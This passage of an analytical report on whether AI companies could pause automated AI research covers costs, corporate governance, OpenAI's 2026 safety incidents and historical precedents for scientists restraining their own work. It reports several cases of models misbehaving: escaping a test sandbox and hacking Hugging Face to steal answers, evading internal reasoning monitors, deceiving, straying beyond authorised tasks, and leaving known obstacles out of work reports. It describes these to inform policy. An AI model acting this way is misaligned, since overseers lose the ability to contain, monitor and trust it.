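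The contracts are therefore based on the expectation that sales will grow. Automated research might bring that growth, but so might better marketing or cheaper models. Amodei has also said that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If that is still true, the company could absorb some weakness in sales over half a year.

Some of OpenAI's suppliers are also shareholders. OpenAI announced $110 billion of investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, both of which provide it with computing. Microsoft has invested $13 billion for a 27% stake, and OpenAI lists their close ties as a business risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. These suppliers would lose sales if OpenAI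 bought less computing, but they could also lose their investments if they drove it into bankruptcy, so they have a reason to let OpenAI pay later.

Some terms of the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft also depended on a capability. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel verified that it had built AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point or in 2030, whichever came first. These terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach AGI sooner, because a pause could prolong its payments. But they did not oblige OpenAI to continue, because they set no deadline for reaching AGI, and an automated AI researcher would not necessarily count as AGI.

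### What a six-month pause would cost

Anthropic has published enough information for a rough estimate of the effects of a six-month pause in which it stops training more capable models but keeps selling its existing ones.

Six months' share of the $70.7 billion due in the year after September is about $35 billion. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on computing for customers, so research took about 80% of the total. If the same split holds, about $28 billion of the six-month bill would pay for research computing, and Anthropic would waste all of that money if the research chips stood idle.

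It would probably also lose sales. Revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from the second. Without a pause, growth of 20% a quarter would bring in $44.8 billion over the next two quarters. The table shows what happens if the pause reduces that growth.

| Revenue during the pause | Six-month revenue | Lost revenue | Total cost if research chips stand idle | Total cost if half do other useful work |
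|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 10% a quarter | $39.2bn | $5.6bn | $34bn | $20bn |
| Stays level | $33.9bn | $10.9bn | $39bn | $25bn |
| Falls 10% a quarter | $29.0bn | $15.8bn | $44bn | $30bn |

The middle row implies a cost of $25 billion to $39 billion, or roughly 2% to 3% of Anthropic's value at its IPO. The cost could be lower, because Anthropic would save money by serving fewer customers. Anthropic could also move idle research chips to customer work and rent fewer at short notice. It spent $5.0 billion on such rentals in the third quarter, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. But the cost could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the pause and never return.

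Anthropic could afford this. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the IPO at $131 billion, and the IPO raised about $79 billion more before fees, from 956 million shares sold at $83. The total is almost six times the computing bill for the six months.

If a much longer pause kept sales at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year for several years, Anthropic could not pay for its computing out of revenue. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, with $70.7 billion in the first year and an average of about $117 billion a year after that.

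OpenAI has published less, and its position looks weaker. In March it projected spending $665 billion through 2030. If that covers five years, it averages about $67 billion per half-year, though the early years will probably cost less. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $13.1 billion. In July it forecast that it would use up $278 billion in cash, so it relies heavily on new investment. A pause that frightened investors could therefore hurt OpenAI more than the idle chips would.

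The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 had not cut off this money. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the new funding on 6 November, during the fall. Oracle said it had secured all the financing it needed for its OpenAI data centres (ServerNews, 2026, *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*). Anthropic's shares ended their first day 17% above the IPO price even as US share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). If AI shares fell much further, OpenAI might have to choose between pausing and raising money on acceptable terms.

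Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises boards to have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including which computing bills would continue and what the company would owe its customers. On the assumptions above, with level revenue and idle research chips, a 90-day pause would cost Anthropic about $18 billion. A board that had budgeted for that sum would find it easier to approve a pause.

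### What directors may decide

The common claim that directors must maximise profit is closest to the truth for ordinary corporations such as Alphabet and Meta. Under Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, directors of an ordinary corporation must act for the benefit of the corporation and its shareholders. In a 2010 case about the website Craigslist, a Delaware court held that directors could not adopt a takeover defence whose purpose was to protect a social mission at the shareholders' expense.

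A Delaware court applied similar reasoning to Meta in 2024. A shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm the company did to the wider economy, because most of its shareholders owned shares in many other companies. The court dismissed the case, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that company. By this reasoning, the directors of an ordinary AI company have no duty to shareholders to consider the damage that an AI accident would do to everyone else.

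Alphabet's directors could still pause. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts do not normally second-guess directors who are informed, have no conflict of interest and honestly believe they are acting in the company's interest. The directors could reasonably conclude that an unsafe automated researcher might lead to lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of Google's customers. Their legal position would be weak only if they announced that a pause was bad for shareholders, even in the long run, and that they were pausing anyway for the sake of humanity.

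Directors can also face claims for failing to monitor a central risk. In 2021, after two fatal crashes, a Delaware court let shareholders proceed with a claim that Boeing's directors had failed to oversee aircraft safety. Such claims must meet a very demanding standard, and oversight law would not specify when an AI company should pause. But directors who ignored repeated warnings about an automated researcher could face more legal risk than directors who paused to investigate them.

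Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's directors can therefore cite the safety of people outside the company as a reason for pausing, without having to show that the pause will eventually be profitable.

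The balancing duty is very hard to enforce in either direction. Under the Delaware statute, directors satisfy it if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so the people whom an AI system might harm cannot bring this kind of claim. At a listed company, shareholders need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. At Anthropic's IPO price, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares, which many investment funds could easily afford.

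If Anthropic's board paused for six months after reading a worrying risk report, and a fund sued because the shares had fallen, the directors could point to the report, their meeting minutes and the company's stated purpose, and would very probably win. But the same defence would probably work if they had read the report and decided to continue. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the founders' belief that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Directors who share this belief could sincerely conclude that continuing serves the public.

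### OpenAI's restructuring terms

OpenAI's directors work under stricter rules on safety. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it placed its business in a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which initially owned about 26%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

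- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own rules would allow it.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be one of its members.

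OpenAI's mission condition goes further than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation. Under that ordinary duty, Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against safety. OpenAI's directors must not consider those interests at all when making a safety decision. If OpenAI's directors decided that the mission required a pause, a shareholder would have little basis for complaining that they had ignored the cost.

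But these conditions have weaknesses. The power to halt a release may not cover an automated researcher that OpenAI uses only internally, although the committee can also require other safeguards. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and directors could decide that this requires staying at the frontier, as Pachocki has argued. The nonprofit could also lose money from a pause. Its original 26% share of a company worth $1.25 trillion would be worth $325 billion, so a 10% fall in value would cost it more than $32 billion.

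The attorneys general may be better placed than shareholders to enforce the conditions, because they do not lose money when OpenAI slows down. But they would need to learn about a dangerous internal system and show that the directors had not genuinely applied the mission. A court might struggle to distinguish a bad safety judgement from a commercial decision that OpenAI had described as a safety judgement.

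### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people without a financial interest in the company some control over it. The trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Anthropic looks for trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to Anthropic, they now include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

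The trust has no general power to order a pause. If its trustees thought Anthropic should stop, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the board could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That could take weeks, during which the automated researcher might keep working.

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the company must regularly brief the trust on model training and risks, and needs its approval when choosing outside reviewers. Directors need only consult the trust before changing the framework, so it could not veto a revision that weakened a commitment to delay. It could remove the directors who had approved the change.

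Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors angered by a pause, or by a decision to continue, could therefore sell their shares but could not vote the leadership out. Mowshowitz also reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the trust controls the board only as long as they accept it.

Outside shareholders would find it very difficult to enforce the trust agreement in court. Sharma explains that they must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing, and keep that share throughout the case. At Anthropic's valuation, this probably means owning shares worth tens of billions of dollars. Voting trustees, the company and the founders' entity can also enforce the agreement, but the last two may be the ones the trust is meant to restrain.

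### Which obligations could stop a pause

| Obligation or expectation | Effect on a six-month pause |
|---|---|
| Investors' hopes for automated research | Could make it more expensive by lowering the share price and raising the cost of new money |
| Computing contracts | Make it expensive, because most bills continue |
| Directors' duties at Alphabet or Meta | Allow it if directors honestly think it serves the company in the long run |
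| Directors' duty to balance at Anthropic | Allows it, and lets directors give public safety as the reason |
| OpenAI's 2025 conditions | Support it if directors decide that the mission requires it |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Could support it by changing the board |

No known obligation in the table would block a six-month pause. The closest thing to a block is financial, and would come later, if the pause lasted so long that the company could neither pay its suppliers nor raise more money. OpenAI might reach that point sooner than Anthropic.

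Companies could reduce this danger when they sign new contracts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already has to check that major contracts are consistent with the company's safety framework. The officer could ask for a clause that lets Anthropic postpone part of its minimum payments if an independent auditor confirms that it has paused training for safety reasons. Suppliers would charge for this flexibility, but Anthropic would know how much a pause would cost before deciding whether to pause.

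## What companies did when a threshold came near

No known contract or law would have blocked a six-month pause at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, so their actions are evidence of what they were willing to do. The fullest record comes from OpenAI, which slowed parts of its work several times between July and September as it approached a cybersecurity threshold. However, OpenAI's plans did not depend on hacking ability as they do on automated research.

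### The shutdown of 20 July

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers, Fortune reported. After discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July, then restored it with many more restrictions.

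OpenAI also paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly and reviewed the paused projects one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks. Other research continued. Some experiments with Astra-class models also went ahead, but most of their computing power up to 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements.

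OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. Still, the decision to pause was probably not hard. A bank that found intruders in its payment system would shut the system down, whatever it thought about more distant risks. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will interrupt training after an accident, but much weaker evidence that it would do so before one.

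The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which any pledge to stop when danger appears depends on. The company had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest.

### The charge that OpenAI had already crossed its red line

On 25 July, during the two-week pause, several outside experts told Fortune that the models in the Hugging Face incident appeared to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation and whether it would have those safeguards before going further. Tyler Johnson, founder of a watchdog group called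 the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading of the framework the models had reached that level, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers, under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report.

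The framework's wording left room for dispute. A model can be Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, and Johnson conceded that the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough. A model can also qualify if, given only a general goal, it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. Whether the model met that second condition would depend on how well protected Hugging Face was and how new the attack was, neither of which outsiders could easily judge.

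OpenAI later answered the charge only indirectly. In August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in September it described Astra, which was not involved in the incident, as the first model it had designated Critical. So OpenAI had not rated the other model in the incident Critical, but it did not explain why in these statements.

A similar dispute arose in February, when safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could. Johnson argued in July that the models in the Hugging Face incident clearly could work this way. Both disputes were about how to interpret the rule, and in both the company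 bound by it had the final say.

### Astra in August

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would be slower until the right safeguards were in place.

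OpenAI's delay of Astra may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The delay is better evidence of restraint than the July shutdown, because Astra had not attacked anyone and OpenAI acted on test results.

On 18 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that a significant number of Astra projects remained paused. It was moving safety and alignment projects to the more secure systems first. The large run restarted on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, but some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. If the hold on the large run began with the shutdown of 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

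### Where the computing power went

OpenAI later published data on how the restrictions affected its use of chips for reinforcement learning. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, not counting any earlier decline. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that other models had been using almost three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, since a 17.2% rise in the other models' allocation offset most of the 59.2% fall in Astra's. The table applies this to 1,000 chips.

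| Chips used for | Before the restrictions of 7 August | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 |

Astra-class models used 151 fewer chips, other models used 128 more, and total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says this fits reports from its researchers, who found other uses for computing power they could no longer use for Astra. The figures cover one week and one kind of training, so they do not show how much the restrictions slowed the company's research overall.

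In July, OpenAI shut down a service that many projects shared, and the company's total computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply. But most of the chips moved elsewhere when it restricted one class of models in August.

Moving the chips did not evade the August restrictions, which were meant to keep a dangerous model secure. It would matter far more in a pause over automated AI research. If OpenAI stopped training its best research agent because it had crossed the Critical threshold for self-improvement, researchers could move the chips to a slightly weaker model and use that model to design a successor. The risk that prompted the pause would then keep growing. OpenAI writes that computing power under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses", and that discussions about the pace of AI should cover those uses.

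### Critical on 1 September, released on 3 September

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In the tests behind this decision, the company's experts gave Astra a goal and some standard tools but did not suggest how to proceed. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and worked out how to exploit them.

The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI could have cited this result to keep the model at High, but to its credit, it chose the rating that required stronger safeguards and drew more scrutiny.

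The rating did not cause a new pause, because OpenAI announced at the same time that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It had restarted its largest run four days earlier, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's promise to halt would apply if a model was Critical and its safeguards were inadequate, but OpenAI never publicly said that both were true of a model at the same time.

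A supporter of the framework could say that this is how an if-then commitment should work, because OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards while the evidence was uncertain and had them ready when it became firm. A critic could reply that a company that decides both when to declare that a threshold has been reached and whether its safeguards are good enough can always make the two decisions coincide. The events of August and September fit both views.

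OpenAI had some evidence that the safeguards worked. It built a test based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation in the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets that the model was not supposed to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Six days later, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The company released Astra knowing that one of its main safeguards was becoming weaker, because it judged its safeguards as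 a whole to be strong enough.

OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened these protections. The model went first to a limited set of organisations. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised to release it to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, but Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

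One of the new rules applied directly to AI research. An Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation and then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI's researchers do much of their work through coding agents, so the same kind of checkpoint could delay internal use of a more capable research agent, which a rule about public release would not cover.

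### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

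This was a bigger sacrifice than the summer pauses in one respect, because OpenAI abandoned the release instead of postponing it by a few weeks. It did so because of the model's behaviour, and a company automating its research would need to act on the same kind of evidence. An agent that hides failed experiments is dangerous in a laboratory even if it hasn't crossed a capability threshold.

OpenAI stopped a release but did not stop developing stronger models. On 26 October it published a safety report on a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the news that it had shelved the release.

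The new model was not clearly better behaved than the one OpenAI had released in September. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles in reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve. OpenAI's standard had stopped one model, but it did not require each new model to be easier to trust than the last.

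### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, its threshold for the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. However, the company wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic did much of this anyway. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its decision. The report was a sensible precaution, but writing one is a much smaller burden than pausing.

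Anthropic and OpenAI handled their doubts differently. OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, so it applied stricter controls in case the model had them. Anthropic found it hard to rule out AI R&D-4 but declared its model below the threshold and published a report. Both approaches are defensible, because AI R&D-4 covered only junior work, while a model with Critical abilities could attack well-protected systems. But a company that only has to believe its model is probably below a research threshold could continue for much longer than one that has to rule the threshold out.

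Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The new version was a complete rewrite that must have been under way well before 10 February, so the decision probably did not prompt it. Even so, Anthropic never had to decide how to respond to a model that crossed the older, lower threshold.

Anthropic had once before loosened a rule after failing to meet it, though on a much smaller matter. In a review of its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason before answering, although it thought the risk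 of seriously underestimating the model's abilities was low. Few outsiders would have learned of these lapses if Anthropic had not reported them.

### OpenAI's first High rating for self-improvement

OpenAI's ratings for AI self-improvement changed within about four months. The table gives them beside the cybersecurity ratings for the same models.

| Model | Date of system card | AI self-improvement | Cybersecurity |
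|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | Below High | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Below High | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | Below High | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | High | Critical |

The July ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the November ratings from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relied on its debugging test and four others, which included data science competitions and writing fast programs for OpenAI's own chips. Six of the debugging tasks tested alignment work by checking whether the model, without being told what to look for, could rediscover misbehaviour that OpenAI had found in real experiments.

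OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra available to developers and in its coding agent, Codex, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The release did not break OpenAI's framework, because the High threshold calls for security controls rather than a halt. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with admitting that the model had reached High "rather than dodging", and noted that the company had increased monitoring and checked the model's alignment. He did not expect these measures to be enough "if it mattered most".

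OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this level that it had deployed externally. That wording leaves open whether an internal model had reached High earlier. The internal date matters more for AI research, because a company could use a High model to develop the next generation for months before the public saw a rating.

This was the closest OpenAI had publicly come to the capability it wants to build, and it responded with more safeguards and a product launch. The episode provides no evidence that OpenAI would halt at Critical, where it would have to stop work on something close to its goal for 2028. An optimist could say the safeguards were enough at this stage, since a model that helps each researcher as much as a good engineer would is still far from one that replaces them all.

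Anthropic may face a similar decision sooner. In November it warned investors that it could soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The same month, it announced a training delay of at least six weeks, about as long as OpenAI appears to have held back its largest run in the summer. Both delays were long enough to tighten security and run more tests. Working out how to check the research of an AI better than a company's own scientists might require a pause of a year or more, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has paused for nearly that long.

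## Earlier cases of researchers restraining their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far restrained their own work for weeks at a time. Scientists in other fields have promised to do so for longer, and some kept their promise. The relevant precedents are cases where people restrained a capability they were developing themselves. Unlike an outsider who calls for a ban, a researcher who stops may lose a discovery, a grant or a lead over rivals.

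### Nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940

In early 1939, physicists had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might be used in a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working at Columbia University, wanted to keep the results of research on such reactions secret from Nazi Germany.

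*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the plan from the participants' papers and interviews. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately. Nobody would have to stop an experiment or lose credit for a discovery.

Very few laboratories could do the crucial experiments, and most of the physicists Szilard's group approached agreed to withhold publication. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and had the group's papers held back. Leading British physicists promised their support.

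Frédéric Joliot, who led the French team, refused. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, Smyth attributes the refusal to the publication of a single letter. According to Weart, Joliot also disliked secrecy, doubted that every laboratory would keep such an unusual pact, and expected the news to reach Germany anyway, while his team feared it would struggle to raise money for industrial nuclear power if others published first. The Columbia group gave up after about three weeks. On 22 April the French published their estimate of the number of neutrons, and scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments.

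Joliot's refusal shows that one participant's doubts about the others can end a pact that nearly everyone supports. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia.

A second attempt succeeded in 1940, after war broke out in Europe. Fermi had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it would work well in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

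That June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists decided which papers to hold back, and Breit expected to publish these eventually with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published on fission, with no government involvement. The war had changed many minds, and the editors could enforce the agreement because physicists needed the journals.

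However, the physicists restricted only publication, while the research continued and led to the atomic bomb. An AI company could follow this precedent by keeping its automated researcher secret, without pausing development.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1974 biologists could insert it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In July of that year, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

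- Giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings found in bacteria

The 11 signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped develop the technique, and the letter cites the signatories' own experiments. They did not seek to restrict most of molecular biology, and they advised only caution about work with ordinary animal DNA. They admitted that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed.

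Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The signatories had also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the moratorium a natural end. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on conditions under which research could resume. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the field, issued rules that matched safety measures to the risk of each experiment. Berg and colleagues had asked the NIH for guidelines in their original letter, so they had never expected to rely on the voluntary pledge alone.

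Fear of outside control contributed to the scientists' restraint at Asilomar. Lawyers at the meeting warned that others would step in if the scientists did not take the lead (Michigan Public, 2025). The historian Luis Campos says the meeting began setting guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). Some people therefore see Asilomar as a self-serving attempt to avoid regulation, one of several competing interpretations in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. That may be partly true, but the scientists did stop their experiments, and self-interest may have made their promise easier to keep.

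Some of them later had doubts. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", and in 1977 Berg did not know whether he would do it again, according to Distillations. By then, legislators wanted to control the research and activists wanted to ban it. AI executives could conclude that a company that pauses as a warning may attract restrictions it did not want.

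Most of the signatories were university scientists, who risked losing time and credit for being first, rather than a business. The biotechnology industry barely existed, although *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how commercial hopes were already causing tension with safety concerns. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. If the same dispute had arisen a few years later, some of the people deciding whether to stop would have had to answer to investors.

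### Transmissible bird flu

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported creating versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. After an intense public debate, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced on 20 January 2012 that they would pause such work for 60 days. They extended the pause after a meeting at the World Health Organization, and it lasted just over a year.

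The researchers themselves decided when to end the pause on H5N1 transmission research. In October 2012 Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had settled the safety conditions and that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to do so. They also considered the experiments essential for preparing for a pandemic. AI companies make a similar argument when they say they need automated researchers to make later systems safe.

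CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that the molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* also regretted the lack of an independent assessment. The pause had given the researchers time to explain their work, but nobody else had gained the power to decide whether they should continue.

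Once the pause ended, Fouchier planned to resume some experiments within weeks with non-NIH funding. Kawaoka had to wait because American agencies had not finished their funding rules. Both men had signed the same pledge and wanted to restart, so Kawaoka's longer wait shows that funders had much more power than the pledge to hold back research.

The US government used this power more widely in October 2014, after a series of accidents at its own laboratories. It stopped funding research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals, except for urgently necessary work. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that the pause covered every federal agency, so nobody could avoid it by applying to a different one. The health department lifted its pause in December 2017, when it adopted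 a system for reviewing risky proposals.

That system examined only four projects in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create the pathogens in question. Epstein writes that either many of these respondents had misunderstood the definition or the policy was missing most of the research. A review does not help if nobody refers the dangerous projects to it. The same problem arises when AI companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold.

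In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned funding for seven kinds of experiment that make biological agents more dangerous, instead of requiring review. Under its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, scientists must declare in writing whether their work might fall under the ban, and an independent board may audit up to 25% of the negative declarations. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

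Even scientists who favour tighter control have criticised the policy's wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said it could prove either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research, including privately funded work. A policy with the same limit would not cover most research at leading AI companies, because it is privately funded.

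### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing makes changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that later generations can inherit. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made this much easier. In 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, joined Berg, Baltimore and others in strongly discouraging any attempt to make heritable edits in people. That December, the organisers of an international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

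In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

He Jiankui was not one of the scientists who had called for restraint, so his case is weak evidence of whether people keep their own promises. It does show that a promise by a field's leaders may not stop the many others who can do the work. CRISPR was cheap and widely available, and the summit's organisers had no power over laboratories. A court could punish He only after the girls had been born. A leading AI model is much harder to build unnoticed because it requires a very large number of chips, though the number needed for a given level of ability falls as methods improve.

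### Mirror life

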